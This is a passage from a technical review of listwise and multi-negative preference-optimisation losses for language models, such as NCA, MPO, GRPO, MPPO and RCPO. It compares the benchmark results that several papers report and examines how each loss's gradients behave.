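A second experiment compared one negative with several more cleanly. The team kept the best response and the hyperparameters fixed and varied the number of negatives. With one negative, where InfoNCA is ordinary DPO, the model scored 7.38 on MT-Bench and 90.7% on AlpacaEval. With two it scored 7.59 and 90.2%, and with three it scored 7.63 and 92.4%, so the AlpacaEval score fell slightly before it rose. As in the S-DPO experiments, part of the gain could come from the larger gradient weight of longer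 lists.

### NCA and absolute likelihood

InfoNCA allows the same likelihood displacement as DPO, because it depends only on differences between implicit rewards. Its companion, NCA, comes from a guessing game with a single response, which came either from the ideal policy or from the reference policy with equal odds. According to the model, the chance that it came from the trained policy is π_θ/(π_θ + π_ref), which is the sigmoid of the log-ratio. There is no second response to cancel against, so the level of the implicit reward enters the loss:

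$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCA}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[t_i\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_i)\big)+\tfrac{1}{K}\log\sigma\big(-\hat r(x,y_i)\big)\Big]$$

The first term raises each response's implicit reward in proportion to its target, and the second lowers all of them. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the two terms balance when the implicit reward equals log(K t_i). A response whose target is above the average of 1/K therefore ends up with a positive implicit reward, meaning it is more likely than under the reference policy. With four responses and the whole target on the winner, the winner's implicit reward is log 4, or about 1.386.

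In the earlier example of displacement, the preferred response's log-probability falls by 2 and the rejected one's by 6. This change reduces the DPO loss almost to zero but raises the two-response NCA loss from 1.386 to 2.192, so training with NCA would discourage it.

Chen, He and colleagues measured this on UltraInteract, a set of reasoning problems with one preferred and one rejected solution each. The likelihood of preferred solutions fell under DPO and rose under NCA. Averaged over eight tests of reasoning, programming and mathematics, Mistral 7B scored 24.5% before preference training, 25.5% after DPO and 35.7% after NCA. Nearly all of NCA's lead came from three sets of school-level word problems, and DPO did better on the programming test HumanEval. The larger Mixtral 8×7B scored 56.3% before preference training, 50.1% after DPO and 57.9% after NCA. Both methods used β = 0.1. In a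 separate search on UltraFeedback, DPO sometimes collapsed at particular settings while NCA did not, so DPO might have done less damage here with a better β.

These results concern pairs, so the benefit comes from the anchor, not from longer lists. On UltraFeedback's lists of four responses, NCA scored below InfoNCA on both automatic tests. Keeping the preferred response's probability up seems to matter most when that response is a correct solution the model should reproduce, and less when it is only the best of four acceptable answers.

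### MPO and the split at the mean

Top-1 losses treat a runner-up with a mark of 8 as a negative. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Preference Optimization*, avoid this by allowing several winners. Responses that score above the list's mean form an accepted set Y⁺, and the rest form a rejected set. The loss is the negative log-probability that a single softmax draw from the whole list falls in the accepted set:

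$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MPO}}=-\log\frac{\sum_{i\in Y^+}e^{\hat r(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{\hat r(x,y_j)}}$$

This loss is the same as the S-DPO loss when there is one accepted response, and the same as pairwise DPO when there is one accepted and one rejected response. Responses that score above the average are accepted, so the split depends on the distances between scores. Scores of 9, 8, 6 and 3 average 6.5, so two responses are accepted. Scores of 9, 3, 2.9 and 2.8 average about 4.4, so one is accepted and three are rejected.

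MPO's condition is weaker than the one in *Mult-DPO*, where every liked item must outrank every negative. MPO only requires some accepted response to come first, which makes the loss easy to compute. But the loss divides the total upward push on the accepted set in proportion to exp r̂, so most of the push goes to the accepted response the model has already raised most. If two accepted responses have implicit rewards of 2 and 0 and two rejected ones are at 0, the pushes on the accepted pair are 0.170 and 0.023. The second accepted response gets this smaller push even if the judge scored it higher.

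A weighted version, W-MPO, multiplies each exponential by a factor that grows with the response's distance from the mean score, so responses far above or below the mean count for more. The next table shows the push on each response at the start of training, for responses scored 9, 8, 6 and 3. The gentle weights are exp(0.1 × distance), which the published code produces at the paper's best settings, and the strong weights are exp(distance).

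| Loss | Mark 9 | Mark 8 | Mark 6 | Mark 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCA, α = 0.01 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| InfoNCA, α = 1 | +0.45 | +0.01 | −0.21 | −0.25 |
| MPO | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| W-MPO, gentle weights | +0.26 | +0.24 | −0.21 | −0.29 |
| W-MPO, strong weights | +0.49 | +0.18 | −0.03 | −0.64 |

This works only if the distance is absolute, as it is in the paper's main text and code. An appendix uses a signed distance, which would shrink the worst response's exponential and so reduce the pressure on it, the opposite of the stated aim.

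Gupta and colleagues also present a theorem that extra responses reduce bias in an attribute such as length, at a rate of 1/√n for n preferred responses. The proof assumes that the trained model's average length equals the average length of its preferred training responses. This assumption is doubtful because MPO pushes the accepted responses unevenly. The theorem also provides little information about MPO itself, because averages of larger samples are more accurate whatever the method.

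The experiments by Gupta and colleagues are more useful. They trained two base models on UltraFeedback's fixed responses and ran all the losses below themselves. The version with one winner and three negatives is S-DPO. LC is the length-controlled win rate (%) on AlpacaEval 2, and AH is the win rate on Arena-Hard.

| Loss | Mistral 7B, LC | Mistral 7B, AH | Llama 3 8B, LC | Llama 3 8B, AH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
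| DPO, one pair | 16.6 | 12.7 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| All-pairs training | 14.9 | 8.8 | 16.3 | 13.7 |
| InfoNCA | 14.8 | 9.7 | 15.9 | 14.8 |
| One winner, three negatives | 15.2 | 10.1 | 17.3 | 15.9 |
| MPO | 18.4 | 13.2 | 18.4 | 18.4 |
| W-MPO | 20.3 | 12.8 | 20.1 | 18.5 |

S-DPO scores lower than single-pair DPO in three of the four columns here, and InfoNCA scores lower in all four. Chen, He and colleagues found the opposite for InfoNCA, on the same dataset and a closely related model. The difference in tests explains part of the conflict, since InfoNCA also beats DPO on MT-Bench in Gupta and colleagues' Mistral results, by 7.0 to 6.7. The choice of rejected response may matter too. Gupta and colleagues describe pairing the best response with the worst as standard practice, and if they did so for their DPO run, it had a clearer contrast than a random pair would give.

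Accepting several winners seems to use the list better than accepting only one. MPO beats the one-winner version in every column, by 1.1 to 3.2 points, with the same responses and nearly the same loss function. UltraFeedback's second-best answers are often good, and MPO doesn't train the model against them.

The evidence that MPO beats a single pair is weaker. Its leads in LC are 1.8 and 1.5 points, while Gupta and colleagues give standard errors of about 1.4 points for similar models. W-MPO leads by more than three points in LC but is level with DPO on Arena-Hard. Every baseline for a given model used the same learning rate, regardless of the size of its gradient. For Mistral, the paper lists a higher rate for MPO than for the baselines. The paper also describes a full-ranking baseline, but the results table has no row for it.

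W-MPO did worse with stronger weights. When the team lowered the constant that divides the scores from 0.1 to 0.01, its LC score on Mistral fell from 20.3 to 14.4. In the code, the smaller constant magnifies the score differences tenfold, as in the last row of the table of pushes, although the team says it compresses them. Magnification fits the result better, because compressed differences would make W-MPO behave like plain MPO, which scored 18.4.

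The paper's largest gain comes from training on responses the model wrote itself. Llama 3 8B Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate of 49.0% with MPO, against 40.3% with DPO. But the DPO figure is copied from the paper on SimPO, a DPO variant without a reference policy. MPO's labels came from a reward model released months after that paper, so the two runs used labels from different sources. A sweep from two to eight responses per prompt avoids this problem, because MPO with two responses is pairwise DPO, and the win rate rose throughout. However, the best of eight samples is usually better than the best of two, and the worst is usually worse, so the gain could come from the larger quality gap between responses as well as from the longer list.

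### Several scores for each response

UltraFeedback scores each response separately for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions, and these scores can conflict. *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds one target distribution for each quality and trains on a mixture of the four, with weights that vary during training. It uses the same cross-entropy loss as InfoNCA.

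λ-DPO had a higher average score than DPO across six mostly multiple-choice benchmarks on all four models tested, by 1.0 to 4.8 points. In control runs that put all the weight on one criterion, either helpfulness or honesty, the average was 45.6%. These runs appear, from their scores, to have used the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, on which DPO averaged 43.7% and the full method 46.2%. If so, about three-quarters of the improvement on that model came from training on a list with soft targets, and the rest from mixing the criteria.

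This is weak support for soft targets. On the two smaller models, DPO and SimPO score almost identically, and their truthfulness scores match to two decimals, so training may have barely changed the model in either baseline. In addition, the benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning, and a better score does not mean that people would prefer the model's answers.

### GRPO and group averages

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced GRPO in 2024 for training on mathematics. The current policy writes a group of K responses to a prompt, and a reward model or an automatic check scores them. Each response then gets an advantage, which is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

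$$A_i=\frac{u_i-\operatorname{mean}(u)}{\operatorname{sd}(u)}$$

Training raises or lowers the log-probability of each response in proportion to A_i, with limits on the update size and usually a KL penalty. For marks of 9, 8, 6 and 3, the advantages are +1.09, +0.65, −0.22 and −1.53. The group mean replaces the critic, a second network that older methods such as PPO train to predict the expected score.

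GRPO resembles a list loss because each response's weight in the gradient depends on the others in its group. But a ranking likelihood uses the policy's own probabilities in its softmax, so the weights shrink once the policy ranks the list correctly. GRPO computes its weights from the judge's scores alone, so a bad response gets the same negative weight however unlikely it has become. The penalty ends because the policy stops generating such responses.

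Fresh samples are therefore essential. Gupta and colleagues included GRPO in their comparison but trained it on UltraFeedback's fixed responses, which other models had written. GRPO raised the models' LC scores from 8.4 to 10.1 and from 6.2 to 8.2. Because this comparison used GRPO without new samples, it does not show how GRPO ranks against DPO in normal use.

*Follow the Winners* (de Vries, Lawrence and Dai, 2026) places both methods in one framework by treating training as inference about a batch of N responses, given some observation of which were better. If the observation is a Plackett-Luce ranking scored by log-ratios, the two-response case is DPO. If the observation is a single winner, chosen by a softmax over the rewards, response n gets the weight u_n − log Σ exp(u_k). The logarithm of the sum is never less than the average reward, so replacing it with the average gives an upper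 bound, u_n − mean(u). This is GRPO's advantage before division by the standard deviation. As de Vries and colleagues acknowledge, raising an upper bound need not raise the original objective, so GRPO is related to the softmax choice model but is not an exact case of it.

The framework also predicts when scores are better than order. Suppose one option always earns 10 and another averages zero with a standard deviation of 100. The noisy option wins 46% of comparisons, so a method that uses only the winners treats the two as near equals, even though their average scores differ by 10. De Vries and colleagues confirmed this in simulations of simple choices, known as bandits. As the noise grew, DPO drifted towards choosing at random, whereas GRPO kept finding the better option if they reduced its learning rate. The result reversed when rewards were occasionally enormous, because single extreme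 scores destabilised GRPO but did not affect DPO, which uses only the order. Such extremes cannot occur when responses are marked out of ten, but they can when the scores are the raw output of a reward model, which has no fixed limits.

They tested their own method on language models but did not compare DPO with GRPO there. Their method imitates the best few of a small random batch of past attempts and uses only their order. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, imitating the best one or two of five matched GRPO. The method collapsed when it imitated the best three, because it also imitated failures whenever a batch had fewer than three successes. On question answering with a search tool, the method scored 35.5%, against a published 33.6% for GRPO. Rewards in both tasks mostly record success or failure, so the scores add little information to the order.

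## Pairs against lists on UltraFeedback: MPPO and RCPO

Two studies trained Llama 3 8B models on UltraFeedback prompts and reached opposite conclusions about list-wise losses. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *MPPO*, compared point-wise, pair-wise and list-wise losses and found a pair-wise one best. Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, found that losses for longer lists outperform pairwise DPO. Part of the conflict comes from naming, because the best "pair-wise" loss in MPPO compares one preferred response with three negatives in a single term, much as S-DPO does.

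### MPPO and its variants

MPPO, from a team at Alibaba's Taobao and Tmall Group, has no reference policy and no β. Its reward is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to a response's tokens:

$$p(x,y)=\prod_{t=1}^{|y|}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})^{1/|y|}$$

PRO uses the logarithm of p, which can fall without limit, whereas p lies between 0 and 1. The gradient of p is p times the gradient of the average log-probability. Other things being equal, the gradient is therefore twice as large for a response with an average token probability of 0.6 as for one at 0.3, and it is small for a rejected response that is already unlikely.

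Xie and colleagues started from a Llama 3 8B model with supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat, a public set of conversations. They trained it on UltraFeedback's four responses per prompt, using GPT-4's scores as labels. Write p_w for the reward of the top-scored response and p₁, p₂ and p₃ for those of the negatives. The best variant, Pair-MNM, has the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Pair-MNM}}=-\log\sigma\big(3p_w-p_1-p_2-p_3\big)$$

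The expression in brackets is three times the gap between the winner and the average negative. Pair-MNM therefore pools negatives as DMPO does, but with a different reward and an extra factor of three.

The other variants use familiar losses with p as the reward. Pair-MNS trains the winner against each rejected response, and List-MLE is the full-ranking loss. Pair-MCS gives each of the six pairs its own term, while Pair-MCM sums the six differences inside one sigmoid. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes up the winner's p in two situations, then the results of the two tests, both judged by GPT-4 Turbo.

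| Variant | Push when all p are equal | Push when the winner has p = 1 and the rest 0 | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pair (Pair-Single) | 0.50 | 0.27 | 5.96 | 19.1 |
| Winner against each (Pair-MNS) | 1.50 | 0.81 | 5.84 | 5.1 |
| Winner against the sum (Pair-MNM) | 1.50 | 0.14 | 6.16 | 21.6 |
| All pairs, separate terms (Pair-MCS) | 1.50 | 0.81 | 5.72 | 14.6 |
| All pairs, one term (Pair-MCM) | 1.50 | 0.14 | 5.77 | 7.8 |
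| Full ranking (List-MLE) | 0.75 | 0.52 | 5.87 | 5.4 |

On Arena-Hard, the fine-tuned starting model scored 3.3, DPO 15.9 and SimPO 23.4. Pair-MNM clearly beat DPO but not SimPO. It beat training on a single pair with the same reward by only 2.5 points. Xie and colleagues give no intervals, but Tang and Feng report 95% intervals of about ±1.4 points for similar win rates on the same 500 prompts, so the 2.5-point lead may be noise. The full-ranking loss did far worse, at 5.4.

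### Whether the scale of the reward explains the result

Rewards between 0 and 1 work poorly in a softmax. Even if the winner has p = 1 and the three negatives have p = 0, the softmax gives the winner a probability of only e/(e + 3), or 0.475. No set of rewards in this range gives the observed complete ranking of four responses a probability above 0.108, compared with 0.042 for a random guess. The loss starts near 3.18 and cannot fall below 2.23.

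As a result, the pushes hardly change as the model learns. When all four rewards are equal, the full-ranking loss pushes the best response up by 0.75 and the worst down by 1.08. When the model has learned the right order and the rewards are 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the pushes are still 0.69 and 0.98. In DPO, the push fades on examples the model already ranks correctly, and Rafailov and colleagues saw models degenerate when they removed the weight that causes this.

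Multiplying p by a constant would fix the problem. With a factor of five, the softmax could give the winner a probability of up to 0.98. Xie and colleagues consider the absence of such a constant a strength of MPPO, since it leaves only the learning rate to tune. In LiPO's experiments, where every loss used DPO's unbounded implicit reward, the full-ranking loss scored nearly as well as all-pairs training. The poor result in MPPO is therefore probably due more to the reward than to ranking.

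But scale does not explain the rest of the table. Pair-Single has the same narrow range of rewards and scored 19.1. When the four rewards are equal, Pair-MNM pushes each response as hard as Pair-MNS does, and the difference between them grows only gradually. Once the winner leads each negative by 0.3, the push on each negative is 0.29 under Pair-MNM and 0.43 under Pair-MNS. It is hard to see how this difference would account for win rates as far apart as 5.1% and 21.6%.

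Putting all six pairs into one sigmoid lowered the Arena-Hard score from 14.6 to 7.8. If Pair-MNM succeeded because of its faster fading, this change should have helped too. Xie and colleagues conclude from the single-term variants that it is enough to pick out one best response and treat the others as negatives. But among the variants with separate terms, all-pairs training beat winner-against-each training by 9.5 points on Arena-Hard, which is evidence against that conclusion.

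The two tests also rank the models differently. The six variants score within half a point of one another on MT-Bench. Two point-wise variants, which fit p directly to GPT-4's score, fell below the starting model there but scored about 13% on Arena-Hard, four times the starting model's win rate. Something other than general quality seems to affect the Arena-Hard scores. Answer length is an obvious candidate, but Xie and colleagues do not report lengths.

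Two more runs would have made the study much more informative. One would use the full-ranking loss with p multiplied by a constant. The other would use Pair-Single with its difference multiplied by three, to show how much of Pair-MNM's small lead comes from the factor and how much from the extra negatives. Without these runs, MPPO is weak evidence against ranking losses.

### RCPO and the S-DPO loss on chat

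Ranked choice preference optimisation (RCPO) turns a model of choice into a training loss. It starts with any formula that gives the probability of a choice or ranking from the rewards of the available responses, replaces those rewards with implicit rewards, and maximises the probability of the observed labels. The Bradley-Terry model gives DPO. The multinomial logit (MNL) model, the economists' name for the softmax choice rule, gives the S-DPO loss, called MNL-PO-Discrete in RCPO. If a judge has ranked the best k responses, the loss is the first k terms of the full-ranking loss.

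Tang and Feng, who published the paper at ICLR 2026, used Llama 3 8B Instruct for their main experiments. Unlike the starting model in MPPO, it had already been through Meta's preference training. The model generated five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, and a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, ranked them. Pairwise methods trained on the best and worst responses, while MNL-PO-Discrete compared the best with the other four.

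GPT-4.1-mini judged the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and held-out UltraFeedback prompts. For the UltraFeedback prompts, it compared each answer with the dataset's preferred response. The table gives win rates in per cent, with 95% intervals in brackets for Arena-Hard. The standard errors are about 0.3 points for the length-controlled rate on AlpacaEval 2, 1.7 for the raw rate and 1.0 for UltraFeedback. "Top 2" means the loss ranks the best two responses and treats the other three as unranked negatives.

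| Loss | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Arena-Hard | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one pair | 41.24 | 40.24 | 32.6 (30.6–34.7) | 62.36 |
| DPO-AllPairs | 33.02 | 38.47 | 29.6 (27.3–31.5) | 51.95 |
| MNL-PO-Discrete (S-DPO) | 41.33 | 48.08 | 35.6 (33.6–37.4) | 64.64 |
| MNL, top 2 | 40.12 | 47.69 | 35.8 (33.2–38.2) | 64.01 |
| Mallows-RMJ, one pair | 39.33 | 48.71 | 36.5 (34.3–38.6) | 66.28 |
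| Mallows-RMJ, best of five | 39.19 | 51.17 | 36.3 (34.6–37.9) | 67.56 |
| Mallows-RMJ, top 2 | 41.95 | 53.01 | 37.2 (35.0–39.4) | 68.91 |

The S-DPO loss beats single-pair DPO by 7.8 points on the raw AlpacaEval rate. This is more than three times the standard error of the difference, so chance in the choice of test prompts is unlikely to explain it. The gain of 3.0 points on Arena-Hard is less certain because the two intervals overlap between 33.6 and 34.7. The gain of 2.3 points on UltraFeedback is also less certain, at about one and a half standard errors. On the length-controlled rate, the two losses differ by 0.09 points. These figures don't measure how much the results would vary if Tang and Feng repeated the training.

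S-DPO's raw gain over DPO disappears after the length correction, probably because the S-DPO model wrote longer answers and GPT-4.1-mini favored them. S-DPO's raw rate is almost seven points above its length-controlled rate, while DPO's is one point below. Tang and Feng ran Arena-Hard and the UltraFeedback test without a length correction, so the same preference could explain the gains there. They do not report output lengths, which would have settled the question.

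Some of their published examples fit this explanation. In one, a multiple-choice question about the meaning of "cacophony", the DPO model and the Mallows-RMJ top-2 model both chose the right option and explained it, but the Mallows-RMJ model also went through the three wrong options. Tang and Feng present the extra explanation as an advantage, and a user might agree, but a length correction discounts this sort of difference.

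### A second judge

Tang and Feng also had GPT-5-mini judge the Arena-Hard answers, and under this judge lists no longer had an advantage over pairs. DPO scored 25.9%, with an interval of 24.7 to 27.3, and the S-DPO loss scored 25.1%, with an interval of 23.1 to 27.0. The Mallows-RMJ loss on a single pair had the highest score, 27.4%, followed by SimPO at 27.2%. Mallows-RMJ with the top two, the best method under the first judge, scored 25.8%, about the same as DPO.

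Every model scored lower when GPT-5-mini was the judge instead of GPT-4.1-mini, but the five MNL and Mallows-RMJ models lost the most. Their scores fell by 9.1 to 11.4 points, while none of the nine older methods scored by both judges lost more than 7.8. On AlpacaEval, the same five models' raw win rates also exceed their length-controlled win rates by the most. These results are consistent with GPT-4.1-mini scoring long answers more favorably than GPT-5-mini does, though the judges may also differ in other ways.

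The choice of baseline also makes RCPO look stronger. Tang and Feng report that their best method beats identity preference optimisation, the strongest baseline outside RCPO, by 4.0 points on the length-controlled rate and 19.5 on the raw rate. They exclude DPO and SimPO from this comparison because both are special cases of their framework. Their best method beats DPO by 0.7 and 12.8 points, and SimPO has the highest length-controlled rate of all the methods, at 44.15%.

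Tang and Feng also don't explain how they tuned the baselines. They show how results depend on β only for Mallows-RMJ with the top two. If they used the same settings for S-DPO and pairwise DPO, that would matter, because S-DPO with four negatives starts with a gradient weight of 0.8, compared with 0.5 for DPO. S-DPO may simply have moved the model further than DPO did towards longer answers, which GPT-4.1-mini prefers.

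On two other base models, Tang and Feng tested only Mallows-RMJ with the top two against DPO and SimPO.

| Base model | Loss | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | DPO | 58.01 | 56.13 | 59.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | SimPO | 54.11 | 47.23 | 57.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Mallows-RMJ, top 2 | 55.64 | 59.82 | 60.9 |
| Mistral 7B | DPO | 23.32 | 19.91 | 16.8 |
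| Mistral 7B | SimPO | 26.32 | 30.13 | 19.3 |
| Mistral 7B | Mallows-RMJ, top 2 | 29.57 | 37.58 | 16.9 |

Raw rates rise more than length-controlled rates on both models. On Gemma, the raw rate is 3.7 points higher than DPO's, but the length-controlled rate is 2.4 points lower. The only large length-controlled gain over DPO is 6.3 points on Mistral, but on Arena-Hard the two losses are level there and SimPO is ahead. The only results for the S-DPO loss itself are on Llama.

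### Why all pairs did worse than one

In both studies, all-pairs training scored lower on Arena-Hard than training on a single pair, by 4.5 points in MPPO and 3.0 in RCPO. The intervals for RCPO's Arena-Hard scores overlap slightly, but the drops of 8.2 points on the length-controlled rate and 10.4 on UltraFeedback are far outside the margins of error.

DPO-AllPairs uses the seven pairs implied by a top-2 ranking of five responses, in which the best response beats the other four and the runner-up beats the remaining three. MNL with the top two uses the same labels and scores 7.1 points higher on the length-controlled rate, 9.2 on the raw rate, 6.2 on Arena-Hard and 12.1 on UltraFeedback. Of the comparisons in the chat experiments that hold the labels fixed, this one most strongly favours a Plackett-Luce loss over pairs.

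In *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments*, Zhao, Wang and Yin make a more general argument against pairs, that the Bradley-Terry model cannot guarantee an accurate ranking of a whole list. But no loss guarantees that for a model trained on limited data. If the labels follow Plackett-Luce, training on pairs targets the same order as training on lists, and the lower efficiency of pairs would not by itself make seven pairs worse than one.

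The starting gradients are also very similar. With five responses at equal implicit rewards, the two losses push them as follows:

| Loss | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Ranks 3 to 5, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNL, top 2 | +0.80 | +0.55 | −0.45 |
| DPO on the seven pairs, summed | +2.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |

The two sets of pushes have a cosine similarity of 0.99, so they differ mainly in size, and the pairs' pushes are about twice as large. If the seven pairs enter training as separate examples, each prompt also appears seven times per epoch and its best response four times. Either the larger pushes or the repetition could make the model overfit or drift too far from the reference policy. The AlpacaEval results are consistent with this. DPO-AllPairs has a raw win rate 5.5 points above its length-controlled rate, so its answers were probably long, yet the judge still rated them lower than DPO's.

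Noisy labels are a less likely cause. Five answers from one model are often similar in quality, so the reward model must sometimes rank them wrongly. Training on only the best and worst answers avoids most of these close comparisons. But MNL with the top two uses the same doubtful comparisons and did not show the same drop in performance.

Results from other studies vary too much to support a general conclusion about all-pairs training. Gupta and colleagues, who used one learning rate for every baseline, also found it worse than training on a single pair for both of their models. In *Ordinal Preference Optimization*, by contrast, all-pairs training beat a single pair by eight points on AlpacaEval with Mistral 7B. All-pairs training may be unusually sensitive to its settings, since its rank changes so much between studies. A fair test would give all-pairs DPO its own learning rate and β, and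 the same number of updates as the list loss.

### A pairwise loss that matches the softmax

The Mallows-RMJ results raise a different problem for lists. On three of the four measures, Mallows-RMJ with only the best and worst responses scores slightly higher than S-DPO with all five, though the differences are within the margins of error. On the fourth, the length-controlled rate, it trails by 2.0 points.

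The loss comes from a family of ranking models that Colin Mallows introduced in 1957. A Mallows model has a central ranking, taken as the correct order, and a dispersion φ between 0 and 1. The probability of an observed ranking is proportional to φ^d, where d is its distance from the central one. Nearly every observed ranking matches the central one when φ is close to 0, and the rankings become almost random as φ approaches 1.

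Most distance measures make the choice probabilities hard to compute because they require a sum over all possible rankings. Feng and Tang, in *On A Mallows-type Model For (Ranked) Choices*, found a distance that avoids this, the reverse major index (RMJ). For each pair of neighboring responses in the observed ranking that is in the wrong order relative to the central ranking, RMJ adds the number of responses below the first of the two. If the central ranking is A, B, C, the ranking B, A, C has a distance of 2 and A, C, B a distance of 1, so mistakes near the top are less probable.

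The chance that a judge picks response y as the best of a list of K is then

$$P(y\text{ first})=\frac{\phi^{\,d(y)}}{1+\phi+\cdots+\phi^{K-1}}$$

where d(y) is the number of responses in the list that the central ranking puts above y. With φ = 0.607 and four responses, the probabilities are 0.455, 0.276, 0.167 and 0.102. These are also the Plackett-Luce probabilities for rewards of 1.0, 0.5, 0 and −0.5, because evenly spaced rewards make each response less likely than the one before by a constant factor.

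The models differ when the rewards are unevenly spaced. If the best response's reward rises from 1.0 to 5.0, its chance of coming first rises from 0.455 to 0.979 under Plackett-Luce but stays at 0.455 under Mallows-RMJ, because the order has not changed. Mallows-RMJ also breaks Luce's axiom. The first response is 2.7 times as likely to win as the third in the full list, but only 1.65 times as likely when the other two responses are removed.

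To get a loss, Tang and Feng let the implicit rewards determine the central ranking. Apart from a constant, the negative log-probability of the judge's choice is −log φ times the number of negatives that the model ranks above the winner. A count changes in jumps and gives no gradient to follow, so they replace each jump with a sigmoid:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMJ}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[-\log\phi(x)\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_i)-\hat r(x,y_w)\big)\Big]$$

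With one negative, the loss differs from DPO's mainly in that it has an upper bound. The next table compares the two losses for a single pair, without the factor −log φ. In the table, d is the negative's implicit reward minus the winner's.

| d | DPO loss | DPO push | Mallows-RMJ loss | Mallows-RMJ push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 3.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
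| 6 | 6.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The two losses behave alike when the model already has the right order by a wide margin. When it has the wrong order by a wide margin, DPO makes its largest updates, while Mallows-RMJ makes almost none. Mallows-RMJ concentrates its updates on pairs that the model scores closely. This prevents a mislabelled pair from dominating training, but the loss also does little to correct a model that is confidently wrong.

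Smoothing also makes the loss depend on the size of the winner's lead. In the original model, only the order of the rewards counts, but the smoothed loss keeps falling as the lead grows. Good results with the smoothed loss therefore support using a bounded loss, and only indirectly support the Mallows-RMJ model of how judges choose.

The factor −log φ(x) gives each prompt its own weight. Tang and Feng estimate it from the entropy of the model's next-token predictions, which measures how uncertain the model is as it reads the responses. They divide the average entropy per token by its largest possible value and take the negative logarithm. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so the largest possible entropy is about 11.8. An average entropy of 0.5 gives a weight of 3.2, and an average of 1.0 gives 2.5. Prompts on which the model is more confident therefore count somewhat more.

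At a weight of 3.2, the starting push on a pair is 0.79, against 0.50 for DPO. Replacing DPO with the Mallows-RMJ loss changes the treatment of badly misranked pairs, the weight of each prompt and the overall size of the gradient together, so the comparison can't show which change produced the gains. Still, a different loss on two responses can have about as large an effect as three more responses. This weakens any claim that S-DPO's advantage over DPO must come from its extra negatives.

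### Longer lists and deeper rankings

The effect of the extra responses is clearer when the Mallows-RMJ loss stays the same and only the list changes. Tang and Feng varied the number of responses and how many of the top ranks the loss uses. The last row for each list length uses the complete ranking. Training on five responses took about 50% longer than training on two.

| Responses | Ranks used | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Arena-Hard |
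|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 39.33 | 48.71 | 36.5 (34.3–38.6) |
| 3 | 1 | 40.28 | 50.49 | 36.3 (34.1–38.8) |
| 3 | 2 | 39.57 | 49.65 | 36.9 (34.7–39.0) |
| 5 | 1 | 39.19 | 51.17 | 36.3 (34.6–37.9) |
| 5 | 2 | 41.95 | 53.01 | 37.2 (35.0–39.4) |
| 5 | 3 | 41.05 | 52.59 | 37.7 (35.8–39.8) |
| 5 | 4 | 39.92 | 51.08 | 37.4 (35.5–39.2) |

Adding more negatives did little by itself. Going from one negative to four, with only the winner marked, raised the raw AlpacaEval win rate by 2.5 points, about one standard error, and left the other two measures almost unchanged. Tang and Feng describe even three responses as a significant improvement over two, but the raw win rate was only 1.8 points higher than with the same loss on a pair, which is within the margin of error. It was ten points higher than with DPO on a pair, but most of that gain came from changing the loss.

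Using the second rank in a list of five helped more, adding 2.8 points to the length-controlled rate. Adding the third and fourth ranks removed most of that gain. Tang and Feng suggest that the order of the weaker responses is harder to judge, so the lower ranks add more noise than information. They recommend short lists and shallow rankings. With the MNL loss, however, using the second rank lowered the length-controlled rate by 1.2 points, while changes in the other three measures were within their errors. On Arena-Hard, all seven intervals in the table overlap.

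There is another reason for caution about the effect of depth. For five responses, the Mallows-RMJ loss with the top two ranks is

$$-\log\phi(x)\Big[4\,\sigma(\hat r_2-\hat r_1)+\sigma(\hat r_3-\hat r_2)+\sigma(\hat r_4-\hat r_2)+\sigma(\hat r_5-\hat r_2)\Big]$$

where the subscripts give each response's rank. When all implicit rewards are equal, every sigmoid has the same slope. The winner gets four units of upward push. The runner-up gets four units down from the first term and three up from the others, a net push of one unit down, and the remaining three responses get one unit down each. Those are exactly the pushes from the loss that uses only the winner, and the same cancellation happens with three or four ranks.

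So at the first step of training, the extra ranks have no effect, and the runner-up goes down as fast as the worst response. The ranks start to matter only when the implicit rewards separate. For example, once the winner leads the runner-up by 3, the first term pushes very little. If the runner-up is still level with the other three, the net push on it changes from 0.25 down to 0.57 up, before the factor −log φ. With one score for each setting, it is hard to tell whether a difference that appears this late could account for 2.8 points. Training each version with several random seeds would show whether the second rank helps.

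## Choosing which negatives to train on

In the RCPO experiments, going from one negative to four changed the results little. All the negatives came from the same model, and answers from one model often repeat the same mistakes. The source of the negatives can therefore matter as much as their number.

Random items from a catalogue are mostly clearly wrong, so a recommender soon has little to learn from them. For chat, researchers can use answers from weaker models, but these may contain mistakes that the trained model would never make. In the PRO experiments, adding more than one answer from Alpaca 7B helped little. The model's own samples contain the mistakes it does make, but a judge has to score them. Negatives that closely resemble the preferred response teach finer distinctions, but more of them are false negatives.

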